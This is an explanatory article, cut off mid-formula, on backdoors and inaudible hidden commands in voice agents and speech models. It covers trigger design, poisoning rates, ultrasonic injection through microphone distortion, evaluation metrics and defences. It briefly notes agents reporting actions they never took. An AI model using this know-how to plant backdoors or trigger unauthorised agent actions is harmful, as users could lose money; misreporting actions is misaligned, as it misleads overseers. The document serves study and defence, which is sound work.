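# Acoustic triggers and backdoors in speech-enabled and multimodal AI agents

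## How voice agents turn sound into actions, and what a backdoor in them is

A voice agent is a program that takes spoken requests and acts on them, such as by booking an appointment or moving money between accounts. The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system that receives speech, keeps track of a task, selects a response or action, and produces speech or some other observable result. The models inside these programs learn from recordings, and someone who can tamper with the recordings or the training can plant a backdoor. This is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose when a certain sound or voice is present, while the model otherwise behaves normally. A backdoor in a program that only writes captions can spoil a caption, but an agent acts on requests, so a backdoor in one can cause a payment.

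### From microphone to action

When a customer tells a bank's phone agent, "Pay the plumber on Friday," the microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage. A converter then samples that voltage, or measures it many thousands of times a second, to produce a long list of numbers. A code example in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* uses 24,000 × 3 zeros as a stand-in recording, which represents three seconds of silence at 24,000 measurements a second.

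Raw samples are hard to learn from, so many speech models start by computing a spectrogram. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the energy in each frequency band. Side by side, the slices form a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Some models skip this step and learn their own features from the samples. The encoder then turns the sound into the internal numbers that the rest of the model uses. Those numbers can carry a lot of information besides the words, such as who was speaking and whether a radio was on.

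After the encoder, there are two main designs. In the older one, called a cascade, a speech front end produces a transcript and passes it to a separate language model or agent. The agent receives "Pay the plumber on Friday" as if the customer had typed it, looks up the plumber, and issues a tool call, a structured request to another program, in this case the bank's payment service. According to *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), cascades remain common because they are modular and work with existing text models. OpenAI recommends them to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for example to run a policy check before the agent replies.

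The newer design uses an audio language model, which takes in encoded sound instead of a transcript. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical build, in which a connector converts the encoder's output into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model processes it together with a written instruction. An audio language model can issue the payment call itself. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, lists OpenAI Realtime and Gemini Live among the products that take audio in and give audio out.

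Some products mix the two. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, presents a model that handles the conversation and leaves deeper reasoning and actions to other models and tools. The conversational model takes in sound even while it talks. In one mode, however, the developer's software writes the request to the backend from running transcripts, so the part that acts receives only text. OpenAI warns that these transcripts may contain mistakes.

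A transcript keeps the words but drops the speaker's voice, tone and background noise. Often this loss doesn't matter, but it can change which action is right. If a second person in the room is whispering to the customer what to say, for example, the agent may need to act differently even though the transcript is the same. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests such cases with 183 scenarios in which the words stay fixed and a change in the sound changes the correct tool call. A cascade that passes on only the words cannot distinguish the two versions. Audio language models could in principle, but many did not reliably use the sound. Of the 23 systems that Mangla could also run on the transcript, only 11 passed a check that the sound affected their actions more than it affected those of a words-only pipeline. In most of the leading systems' misses, they had detected the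 cue but did not act on it.

Older models used the sound even less. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three open audio language models with cascades built on the same underlying language model. Ultravox, one of the three, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. On recognising emotion, where access to the sound ought to help, the three open models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%, while a strong cascade scored 51.8%. These models are well behind current ones, so the scores are out of date, but they are a reason not to assume that a model uses everything in its input.

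For backdoors, though, whether the information is present matters more than whether the model ordinarily uses it. A model that registers a background sound but does nothing with it can still learn a rule that depends on it. The same is true of the front end of a cascade, which receives the speaker's voice even though the downstream agent does not. Krčo and colleagues showed that the encoder of Whisper, a widely used transcription model, retains enough information about the voice to support a backdoor. A compromised front end can react to a feature of the audio by writing the attacker's words into the transcript, which would show the extra words but not what triggered them.

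Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that a system can execute. A cascade produces readable text just before that point, which software or a person can check. When one model interprets the speech, plans and calls tools, the boundary is harder to find. The single-model design keeps more of the sound but tends to leave less to inspect, and neither design rules out a backdoor.

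### Backdoors and hidden instructions

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the bank's speech front end so that it adds "and also pay the second invoice" to the transcript whenever a certain door chime sounds in the background. The chime is the trigger, meaning the sound, change of sound or voice that activates a backdoor. The added words are the payload, the output that the attacker wants the triggered model to give. The attacker planted the backdoor using poisoned data, which are training examples altered to create it. A poisoned example is usually a recording that contains the trigger, paired with a false label, here a transcript with the extra words. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

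A payload can be something other than a command. For a model that sorts recordings by emotion, it is a wrong category. In *Ouroboros* (2026), the payload is silence from models that clean up noisy speech before anything else processes it.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, give a formal version. Write $x$ for a clean recording, $y$ for its correct output, $x'$ for the same recording with the trigger, and $y'$ for the payload. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data produces a model $f_b$ for which

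$$f_b(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_b(x') = y'.$$

The first equation is what makes a backdoor hard to notice, since every ordinary test uses recordings like $x$.

A hidden instruction, also called audio prompt injection, is a command concealed in sound that steers a model whose training nobody has tampered with. If $f$ is the model as its developer intended it, the attacker looks for a sound $x'$ that already gives $f(x') = y'$. Wen and colleagues discuss the adversarial attack, which is similar except that the added sound must also be too slight for a person to notice. A hidden instruction and a backdoor can look the same from outside, because in both a strange noise precedes a strange action. Playing the recording to a copy of the model trained without the poisoned data tells them apart. If the payload still appears, the sound alone is enough to cause it, and if it disappears, it depended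 on a rule in the compromised model.

A defender can remove a backdoor by replacing the model with a clean one. This doesn't work against a hidden instruction, which exploits a model that is working as its developer built it, so a fresh copy has the same weakness. Screening training data doesn't help either, because an attacker can use a hidden instruction without having supplied any of that data.

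### Who could plant a backdoor

The attacker with the least access only contributes training data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026), the attacker adds a faint synthetic sound to a small part of the training set and relabels those recordings, but does not control the model's design or the training method. The *Ouroboros* attacker does not even know what kind of model the data will train. Both scenarios fit a developer who uses outside recordings without checking all of them.

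A supplier of a pretrained model has more control, because the supplier runs the training and hands over the finished weights (the numbers the model learns). Developers routinely build audio language models from ready-made parts, and Fortier and colleagues warn that a part may already contain a backdoor. A malicious supplier needs no access to the developer's data, but the backdoor may not survive if the developer trains the assembled system further on clean recordings. Fortier and colleagues found that a poisoned encoder could pass its backdoor on to an otherwise clean system for emotion recognition but not for transcription.

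The attacker can also be an insider during fine-tuning, when a company adapts a general model to its own purpose. An insider can alter both the data and how the model learns from it, and works on a model close to the version that is deployed. Krčo and colleagues assume access at this stage, whether through an employee, a compromised provider or a poisoned training step.

Once the model is in use, what the attacker needs depends mostly on the trigger. If it is a door chime, someone must play it near the microphone, insert it into the audio stream or wait for one to sound. Other triggers require nothing from the attacker after deployment. *Ouroboros* assumes an attacker who cannot touch the user's audio, so activation has to come from the audio that users supply in normal service. Krčo and colleagues made one person's ordinary speaking voice the trigger. A hidden instruction, by contrast, requires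 no access to training, but the attacker has to get the sound to the agent each time.

### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate, also called the backdoor success rate or attack effectiveness rate, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce it. For transcription, the word error rate is the number of words the model inserted, left out or got wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. This rate is most useful for comparing the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one on the same clean recordings.

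A hypothetical test of the bank's front end uses 1,000 recordings with the chime and 1,000 without it. The clean recordings have 12,000 words in all.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | payload in 930 of 1,000 triggered recordings | 93% |
| False activation rate | payload in 20 of 1,000 clean recordings | 2% |
| Word error rate, unpoisoned model | 600 errors in 12,000 words | 5.0% |
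| Word error rate, poisoned model | 780 errors in 12,000 words | 6.5% |

The word error rate has gone up by 1.5 percentage points, or 180 errors. This overlaps with the count of false activations, because twenty false activations at six extra words each account for 120 of those errors. The other 60 are a general loss of accuracy.

A high success rate, such as 93%, is easy to get on its own. A model that attached the six words to every transcript would score 100%, but people would soon notice the fault. When a model chooses from a fixed set of labels, it will sometimes give the attacker's chosen label even without poisoning. In an early version of their work, Fortier and colleagues reported that an unpoisoned emotion model wrongly labelled about 14% of recordings "angry", the label the attacker had chosen.

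Even a 2% false activation rate is high if the trigger is rare. Suppose the chime is present in one call out of every thousand. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 contain the chime, and 93 of those produce the payload. The other 99,900 calls produce it 1,998 times. More than 95% of the unwanted payments would then come from calls without the chime, and the bank would hear about second invoices long before the attacker got much use out of the backdoor.

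Krčo and colleagues got a similar result in a real experiment, in which they planted the same kind of backdoor in Parakeet, a transcription model, and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, an audio language model. The attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on Parakeet and 92.4% on Qwen. On FLEURS, a set of clean test recordings, Parakeet never produced the payload, and its word error rate rose only from 9.2% to 10.29%. Qwen produced the payload on 19.46% of the clean recordings, and its word error rate rose from 9.90% to 26.32%, so anyone testing it on FLEURS would have noticed a problem.

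Testing on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, might not have revealed the problem. The same Qwen model had no false activations on it, and its word error rate fell from 5.75% to 1.87%. The researchers had included LibriSpeech in the backdoored model's training data. A buyer who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the poisoned model was better. So a false activation rate needs a description of the clean recordings used to measure it, which ideally come from a source the attacker did not use.

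For agents, we also need to count how often a payload in the transcript leads to a harmful action. If the bank's agent acted on 600 of the 930 altered transcripts, the harmful action would follow in 64.5% of the cases where the payload appeared, and in 60% of all triggered calls. Krčo and colleagues report the first kind of figure, which is always at least as large as the second. Counting these actions requires checking the account, because an agent can report an action it never took. *VAmoS Bench* gives the example of a transcript that contains "your card is frozen" when the agent made no tool call.

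Different kinds of evidence about these attacks support different conclusions. Physical theory and hardware tests can establish whether a sound gets through a microphone to the model. Laboratory poisoning shows that a model can learn a backdoor if someone with the right access trains it, but not how often anyone has that access. Experiments with agents show whether a payload or a hidden instruction leads to an action, usually in a simulated service. Trials in rooms and on products are needed to show which attacks still work through a loudspeaker, in a noisy kitchen or after a vendor's own processing. Results from tests of defences, including detector scores, hold for the attacks that the testers tried. They are weak evidence about an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and prepares for it, unless the testers tried that too.

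## Physical theory and hardware tests: when ultrasound can reach a speech model

Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing, so nobody in the room would notice an ultrasonic trigger. However, most speech models take in audio sampled at too low a rate to contain ultrasound. Such a trigger works only if the system keeps an unusually high sampling rate or the microphone converts the ultrasound to a lower frequency.

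### The sampling limit

A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. With fewer than two measurements per cycle, the samples of a fast wave fit a slower wave equally well. Take a 10 kHz tone measured 16,000 times a second. Measurement number $n$ is

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot \tfrac{10{,}000}{16{,}000}\,n\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot \tfrac{6{,}000}{16{,}000}\,n\right),$$

because the two angles add up to $2\pi n$, a whole number of turns. From the samples alone, no software can tell whether the tone was at 10 kHz or 6 kHz. To prevent this confusion, known as aliasing, recording hardware has a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of the converter. Software should apply a similar filter before it reduces the sampling rate of an existing file.

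Most speech models take audio sampled at 16 kHz, or 16,000 times a second. Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, recorded their training phrases at that rate to match Whisper's default. A recording can only hold frequencies below half its sampling rate, so theirs contain nothing above 8 kHz. OpenAI's code example uses 24 kHz, which raises the limit to 12 kHz, still well within human hearing. Ultrasound starts at about 20 kHz, so capturing it requires a sampling rate above 40 kHz. Many phones can record at that rate, but the speech model usually receives a copy with a lower one.

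### A backdoor that needs 44.1 kHz audio

In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Conti and colleagues presented what was, as far as they knew, the first ultrasonic backdoor. They trained small networks to tell apart ten or thirty words from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of single words. The recordings have a sampling rate of 16 kHz, which is too low to capture an ultrasonic tone, so the researchers resampled everything to 44.1 kHz and poisoned a few training examples with a tone just above the range of hearing.

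In the main tests of two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a picture of the sound, poisoning at most 80 training recordings was enough for some triggers to succeed more than 99% of the time. Eighty recordings made up 0.59% of the training set for ten words and 0.21% of the set for thirty. On clean recordings of the thirty words, the smaller network's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.58% to 87.47%, while the larger one's fell from 95.14% to 93.52%.

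A third network was harder to backdoor. It had an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each moment of a recording. When the trigger was short, this layer failed to pick out the tone even with as many as 200 poisoned examples. Koffas and colleagues suggest that attention makes a model more robust. One small network is weak evidence for that, and Bartolini and colleagues later used audible sounds to plant backdoors in Whisper, which relies on attention throughout.

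The resampling probably made the attack easier. Raising a file's sampling rate cannot restore frequencies that the original recording lacked, so the clean examples had almost nothing between 8 and 22 kHz. In the poisoned examples, the trigger was almost the only sound in that band. Speech recorded at 44.1 kHz also has room noise and the hiss of "s" sounds there, and the experiment doesn't show how well the trigger would work alongside them.

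Koffas and colleagues also tested the attack over the air. They ran their poisoned network in a modified Android demo app on a Huawei P9 Lite phone and played the tone from a laptop and from home cinema speakers up to 1.5 m away. In a silent room, the laptop's success rate was high only when the phone was right next to it, while the cinema speakers' rate stayed above 80% at up to 1 m. When somebody spoke, the tone was generally too weak to override the words. An agent with this backdoor might act on a word that nobody had said, but the tone would rarely change how it interpreted a user's speech.

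The researchers used their own app running their own poisoned model, so the test shows that ordinary speakers and a phone microphone can carry the tone, but not that any product would respond to it. Koffas and colleagues say that the attack fails if the system samples at less than 40 kHz, and add that public transcription services accept higher rates. But a service that accepts a 44.1 kHz upload still removes the trigger if it properly downsamples the audio to 16 kHz before the model runs.

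### How a microphone brings ultrasound down

The other route gets around the sampling limit because it operates before sampling. In a perfect microphone, the output would be an exact scaled copy of the incoming sound. A real one distorts slightly, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the distortion as a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2.$$

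Suppose two ultrasonic tones arrive together, at frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$. Squaring their sum produces a product of the two, and by a standard identity

$$2\cos(2\pi f_1 t)\cos(2\pi f_2 t) = \cos\big(2\pi (f_2-f_1)t\big) + \cos\big(2\pi (f_2+f_1)t\big).$$

With tones at 30 and 34 kHz, this gives new tones at 4 and 64 kHz. The squares of the individual tones add 60 and 68 kHz. The low-pass filter, which comes after the microphone and its amplifier, removes all of these except the 4 kHz tone. That tone passes into a 16 kHz recording like any other sound, though nobody in the room could have heard it because the microphone created it.

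The same equation explains why the effect fades quickly with distance. If each ultrasonic tone has amplitude $a$, the 4 kHz tone has amplitude $Ba^2$. In open air, doubling the distance roughly halves $a$, so the amplitude of the 4 kHz tone falls to about a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on two microphones, one from a headphone and one of the tiny silicon type used in phones. A 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both, although the loudspeaker had played only much higher frequencies. Since speech is a mixture of tones, a spoken command shifted up into ultrasound can return to audible frequencies in the same way.

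They then sent such commands to 16 kinds of voice-controlled product, including phones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi. These were hidden instructions, not backdoors. Nearly all the products responded, but at very different distances. A full command worked from up to 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s, 165 cm on the Echo and 18 cm on an iPhone 7 Plus. An iPhone 6 Plus never recognised a full command, and recognised the wake phrase only from 2 cm. All the iPhones were running Siri, so the differences between them probably came from their microphones and circuits. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise.

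*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), published the same month, reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone at 3 m and 80% on an Echo at 2 m.

### What "ultrasonic" means in a backdoor study

In *The Silent Manipulator*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used the microphone's distortion to create a backdoor. Bartolini and colleagues explain that the triggers in the poisoned training data match what a microphone picks up when someone plays a chosen ultrasonic signal. The model learns to react to the audible sound that the distortion produces rather than to the ultrasound itself, so this kind of backdoor doesn't require a high sampling rate. However, the poisoned training data is easier to detect than the attack itself, because a careful listener might hear the trigger.

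"Inaudible" can also mean quiet rather than ultrasonic. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) describes triggers that ordinary phones and laptops can play. In tests on wake words and speaker recognition, they succeeded more than 98.2% of the time in audio files and more than 81.0% over the air. The evidence that people would not hear them is a signal-to-noise ratio below −3.54 dB, meaning the trigger had less than half the power of the background noise. A trigger at any frequency could meet that threshold.

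Some studies don't make clear what they mean by "ultrasonic". In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced seven published backdoors to test a detector. One used an "ultrasonic" trigger, which they credit to Koffas and colleagues and describe as an inaudible high-frequency tone. It succeeded 100% of the time. But both datasets are sampled at 16 kHz, and their description of the set-up doesn't mention converting the recordings to a higher rate.

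They may have converted them, as Koffas and colleagues had, and left out the detail. If they didn't, the trigger cannot have been ultrasonic when it reached the model. A program that writes a 20 kHz tone directly into a 16 kHz file, with no filter, produces the same samples as a 4 kHz tone. A tone slightly below 8 kHz would fit without aliasing, but most people can hear that too. In either case, the detector's near-perfect score on this trigger would be evidence about an audible tone. A playback test could have helped settle this, but Wang and colleagues left the ultrasonic trigger out of theirs.

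A success rate for an "ultrasonic" trigger means little without the sampling rate at the model's input. Readers also need to know whether a microphone picked up the trigger or the researchers only added it to audio files.

### Whether current devices still respond

Published tests suggest that many manufacturers still have not fixed their microphones, though they have had since 2017 to do so. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent inaudible commands through a tabletop to six phones, including two 2024 models, the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6. Across the phones, the median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command. On an iPhone 13 at 50 cm, success fell from 100% to 82% as the researchers turned up the background noise.

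The tabletop route is older. In 2020, SurfingAttack's developers tested a similar method on 17 phone models at a distance of 43 cm, according to Sophos' *Siri and Google Assistant hacked in new ultrasonic attack*. Such attacks still require someone to hide a transmitter under the table where the target phone is placed.

Distance has been the main obstacle to attacks through the air. Loudspeakers distort too, so turning up the power eventually makes the attack audible. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) compare the range of earlier equipment. A single-speaker portable device reached 0.27 m, while a set-up that reached 19.8 m on an iPhone X needed 40 speakers and mains power. Their own device fits in a bag and succeeded 76% of the time at 8.85 m, averaged over Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and two Chinese assistants.

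Other researchers have used frequencies just below ultrasound, which ordinary loudspeakers can reproduce. Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri* describes demonstrations on iOS and Android phones, Google Home, Echo and Microsoft's Cortana, in which the sound could come from a web page. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation Manipulating the Recognition of User Speech in Real Time*, Li, Yan and colleagues designed an inaudible signal that changes how an assistant recognises its user's words as they are spoken. The tone used by Koffas and colleagues mostly failed in that case. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) applies the same theory of microphone distortion to language models that take spoken input.

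These tests all used hidden instructions, but they also show that a backdoor trigger could still reach a model by the same physical route on recent hardware.

### Defences against ultrasound

A model that receives properly filtered 16 kHz audio is already safe from the kind of trigger Koffas and colleagues used. They suggest a low-pass filter but didn't test one. Filtering after the microphone can't stop the other route, in which distortion in the microphone has already moved the ultrasonic signal into the range the filter lets through.

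Zhang and colleagues proposed building microphones that do not respond to ultrasound, and cited the iPhone 6 Plus as proof that a phone can resist it well. For existing microphones, they suggested adding a circuit before the low-pass filter, where the original ultrasound is still present. The circuit could calculate the false speech that the ultrasound would create and subtract it, but they did not report building one.

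They did test a software detector, which looked for traces that the distortion leaves in the recovered speech. It correctly classified all 14 test recordings, half of which were attacks. The test was very small and used only one phrase ("Hey Siri") in synthetic voices. A detector with only 81% accuracy would still classify all 14 recordings correctly in about one of every twenty such tests.

Detectors of this sort also transfer poorly between devices. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) recorded the same attack command on several devices and measured three features that an older detector relies on. One feature differed by 81% between devices. As a result, the detector accepted the attack as genuine speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro.

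Their alternative is a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone and absorbs ultrasound before it gets there. It uses small cavities, each of which resonates at

$$f_0 = \frac{v}{4(h+r)},$$

where $v$ is the speed of sound (343 m/s), $h$ is the depth of the cavity and $r$ is the radius of its neck. To absorb 25 kHz, $h + r$ has to be about 3.4 mm. A single cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, and known attacks range from 16 to 40 kHz, so a simple design would need about 13 cavities. Ning and colleagues placed three of them in a line, 0.1 mm apart. At that spacing the cavities affect one another, which widens the band enough for three to cover the whole range. The cover has open channels for ordinary speech, and every device that wore it still responded to all the normal test commands.

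Ning and colleagues tested the cover on nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, with 30 attempts for each attack. It blocked every ultrasonic command at the distances where earlier studies had reported success, and more than 93% at 0.5 m. The 0.5 m test is the harder one. For the longer distances, the unprotected success rates they quote match those in the older studies, and the longest distance, 19.8 m, was a record set on an iPhone X. Some of the newer devices might have ignored a command from that far away even without the cover. At 0.5 m, if 7% of attempts get through and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once.

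Ning and colleagues acknowledge that a cover with fixed bands can't handle an attacker who keeps changing frequency. It also doesn't protect against electromagnetic interference, which can inject a signal without sound, and it may disable features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

Liu and colleagues' defence uses the microphone's distortion to disrupt ultrasonic commands. The phone's own speaker continuously plays a faint signal at 18 kHz. If an ultrasonic command arrives, the two signals mix in the squared term, which adds interference to the command. Without an attack, the defensive signal has almost nothing to mix with and remains a faint high-frequency noise that hardly affects ordinary speech.

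Since the defender can't know when an attack will start or what frequency it will use, Liu and colleagues optimised the signal over many random delays and frequencies. They aimed to make a speech recogniser get more than 70% of the characters wrong. In tests at 50 cm, the defence stopped over 98% of commands from each of three attacks, and the assistant still responded normally to audible speech. One practical problem is that children can hear 18 kHz, which is why Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz. The tests also didn't include any attack designed to overcome this defence.

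Neither the cover nor the defensive signal has been tested on a backdoored model, and the success rates may not carry over. A defence against spoken commands only has to make the words unrecognisable, but a trigger doesn't need to be a word, and a model could react to a fragment that no speech recogniser would transcribe.

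## Poisoning experiments on small speech classifiers

For a backdoor to work, the trigger must reach the model, and the model must have learned to react to it. Most experiments on how models learn this reaction use small classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Some sort one-second recordings into commands such as "left" and "stop", and others identify which of a few hundred enrolled people is speaking. These classifiers take little compute to train, so one study can poison hundreds of them.

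### Why a network learns the trigger

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its total error on the training examples as small as possible. If $C$ is the set of clean examples and $P$ the set of poisoned ones, the total is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\;+\sum_{(x',y')\in P}\ell\big(f(x'),y'\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose an attacker takes 100 out of 10,000 recordings, adds a door chime to each and labels them all "left", whatever the speaker said. The words are no help in predicting those 100 labels, but the chime predicts every one. A network that learns "chime means left" brings the second sum close to zero. No clean recording contains the chime, so the rule adds nothing to the first sum, and the network goes on recognising words as before.

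The network could also memorise the 100 recordings individually, but then a chime in a new recording would have no effect. Researchers measure success rates on new recordings, so a high rate means the network learned the general rule. In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside the first. They plotted how a poisoned network represents recordings of ten speakers. The clean recordings formed a separate cluster for each speaker, while the poisoned ones formed a single cluster of their own, regardless of speaker.

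The shortcut helps the network only if the trigger is rare in clean data. If 300 clean recordings of other words also had the chime, it would correctly indicate "left" in only 100 of 400 cases, and a network that relied on it would make 300 new mistakes. In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) therefore chose triggers that changed the sound in ways the clean recordings were unlikely to contain.

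If this explanation is right, an attack should be weaker when the labels are true. In a recording of somebody saying "left", the word already predicts the label, so the network gains little by learning the trigger too. An attacker might still want true labels, because a volunteer who checks recordings against their labels would find nothing wrong. In *Going In Style*, only two of the six triggers were effective with true labels. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two triggers that succeeded more than 90% of the time with false labels and 1% poisoning. With true labels, the triggers' average success rates were only 81% and 73%, even at 9% poisoning.

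### Everyday sounds

The simplest kind of trigger is a sound laid over the speech. Two typical attacks, both from 2022, are PIBA, which adds a short burst of noise that works at any point in the recording, and DABA, which adds music or other background sound. Cai and colleagues reproduced both on four networks with 1% poisoning. PIBA succeeded between 92.1% and 98.3% of the time. DABA succeeded more than 99% of the time on every network, but it lowered accuracy on clean speech by up to 3.1 percentage points.

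Cai and colleagues also asked ten people whether five poisoned recordings from each attack sounded natural. The listeners judged none of the PIBA or DABA recordings natural. They might still not have suspected an attack, since many genuine recordings have music or a slamming door in the background.

If the trigger is an everyday sound, the attacker can wait for it to occur. But a common sound is also likely to be in the clean training data, which weakens the link the model learns between the sound and the attacker's label. It will also set off the backdoor at times the attacker didn't choose, which makes discovery more likely.

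### Pitch and guitar effects

Cai and colleagues designed triggers to sound natural to listeners. One raises the pitch of the whole recording and inserts a short, high sound where the speech is loudest, so that the speech masks it. With 1% poisoning, this trigger worked 90.1% to 96.6% of the time, and the ten listeners judged 98% of the recordings natural. The network had learned both parts of the trigger, and raising the pitch without inserting the sound still activated the backdoor in 65% of cases on a ten-word task and 71% on a thirty-word task.

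Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, found that the same attack badly damaged the sound. Software that predicts how people would rate a recording from one to five gave clean speech an average of 4.08 and the attacked speech 1.29. This result is hard to compare with Cai and colleagues' listening test because the recordings differed in length. Cai and colleagues' listeners heard single words, which give little idea of how a speaker normally sounds, so the raised pitch may well go unnoticed there but stand out in the longer speech that Xiong and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues also had only ten listeners, while a predicted rating is weak evidence of what a person would notice.

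*Going In Style* used six combinations of guitar effects, such as distortion and chorus. The best combination reached a 96% success rate with no more than 1% of the training data poisoned. In the paper's listening test, 30 people correctly identified the word in 95% of the unaltered recordings and in 45% to 89% of the altered ones, depending on the effect. The test measured how recognizable the words were, but not whether the recordings sounded odd. Cai and colleagues' listeners judged none of the altered recordings they heard to be natural.

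Two of the combinations of effects also made unpoisoned networks choose a wrong word about 70% of the time on average. This can't account for the 96%, which counts only the times a network chose the attacker's word out of thirty. But an attacker who just wants the system to fail could use such an effect without planting a backdoor.

The attack also succeeded more often when the network performed better on clean speech. Koffas and colleagues tried their two most effective combinations on a hard task with 24 speakers, where the network scored 0.57 out of 1 on clean speech, and the attacks succeeded 41.4% and 77.4% of the time. On an easy task with five speakers, where the clean score was 0.99, they succeeded 89.9% and 99.5% of the time. A better model may therefore be easier to backdoor, because it also learns the trigger better.

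### A different voice or mood

Voice conversion software changes the voice in a recording to another person's but keeps the words. Cai and colleagues used a converted voice as the trigger in attacks on command recognition models, with success rates from 92.3% to 99.6% at 1% poisoning. Their listeners judged all of these recordings natural. The data set contains commands recorded by many different people, so one more voice would not seem strange.

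Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, converted the voice in only part of each word. Poisoning 350 to 450 of about 65,000 recordings produced success rates of 97.5% to 99.1%. The position of the converted part (beginning, middle or end) made no significant difference. A second version planted three backdoors at once, each with its own voice and payload, and had success rates of 98.2% to 99.7%, but it requires control of the training process as well as the data. Huang and colleagues report no listening test. Their main results also omit accuracy on clean speech, so those results don't show how well the poisoned networks would do on an ordinary test.

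In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used the speaker's emotional tone as the trigger. They took recordings of people speaking in several moods, chose one mood, and labelled other people's recordings in that mood with the target speaker's name. With 10% poisoning, the attack's success rate on their two larger data sets ranged from 52.4% for happy speech on one network to 98.9% for neutral speech on another. With 5%, it was generally lower. They didn't run a listening test. The recordings were genuine, so there was no processing to hear, although someone who knew the speakers might have noticed the wrong names.

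The 98.9% success rate for a neutral tone overstates the practical threat. Schoof and colleagues reached their intended poisoning rate by deleting other recordings in the trigger mood, which made a neutral tone a good predictor of the target speaker. Most real collections contain a lot of neutral speech, so tone would predict the speaker much less reliably there. A network that did learn the association would misidentify almost everyone who spoke normally, and its owner would soon notice. Sad speech is a more plausible trigger. For male target speakers in English, it succeeded about 94% of the time on two of the three networks.

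### Rhythm, loudness and tiny delays

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, stretched or squeezed the spoken part of a recording, then adjusted the silence around it to restore the original length. This changes how long syllables last but not the words, voice or pitch, and a listener cannot know how long a given syllable should have lasted. They used speaker-verification and transcription software to check that the voice and words were unchanged. They report a very high success rate at a low poisoning rate on both command and emotion recognition.

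*Speed Master* applied a similar idea to speaker recognition by changing the speed of the whole recording. The attack succeeded 98.7% to 99.6% of the time with 0.6% or 2% poisoning, depending on whether the pitch changed too. Accuracy on clean speech fell by at most 0.7 points.

Ye and colleagues didn't test the worrying possibility that people could set off a backdoor just by talking slowly. They made all the speed changes with software, which can leave small traces in the sound, and the network may have learned those traces instead of the slow speech itself. The high accuracy on clean recordings, which must include some naturally slow talkers, also suggests this.

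Cai, Zhang and colleagues ran a larger listening test than most in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*. One of their triggers makes the loudness rise and fall smoothly, and the other varies the frequency in a similar way. Thirty volunteers judged five recordings of each. They called 96.6% of the loudness recordings and 90.6% of the frequency recordings natural, compared with 100% of the clean ones. At 5% poisoning, the loudness trigger succeeded between 94.8% and 98.0% of the time on four speaker-recognition networks.

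Xiong and colleagues later tested the loudness trigger at the same poisoning rate and got success rates from 61.3% to 97.8%. The largest gap between the two studies was for the RawNet3 network trained on LibriSpeech, with 96.6% in the original study and 61.3% in theirs. They don't explain the difference. The two teams prepared their data and trained their networks separately, and success rates can evidently depend a lot on how this is done.

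Xiong and colleagues' own trigger delays some frequencies slightly more than others. They use an all-pass filter, which leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged and shifts only its phase, or position within the wave cycle. If $\phi_{\text{in}}(\omega)$ is the phase of the original speech at frequency $\omega$ and $\phi_A(\omega)$ is the shift that the filter adds, then

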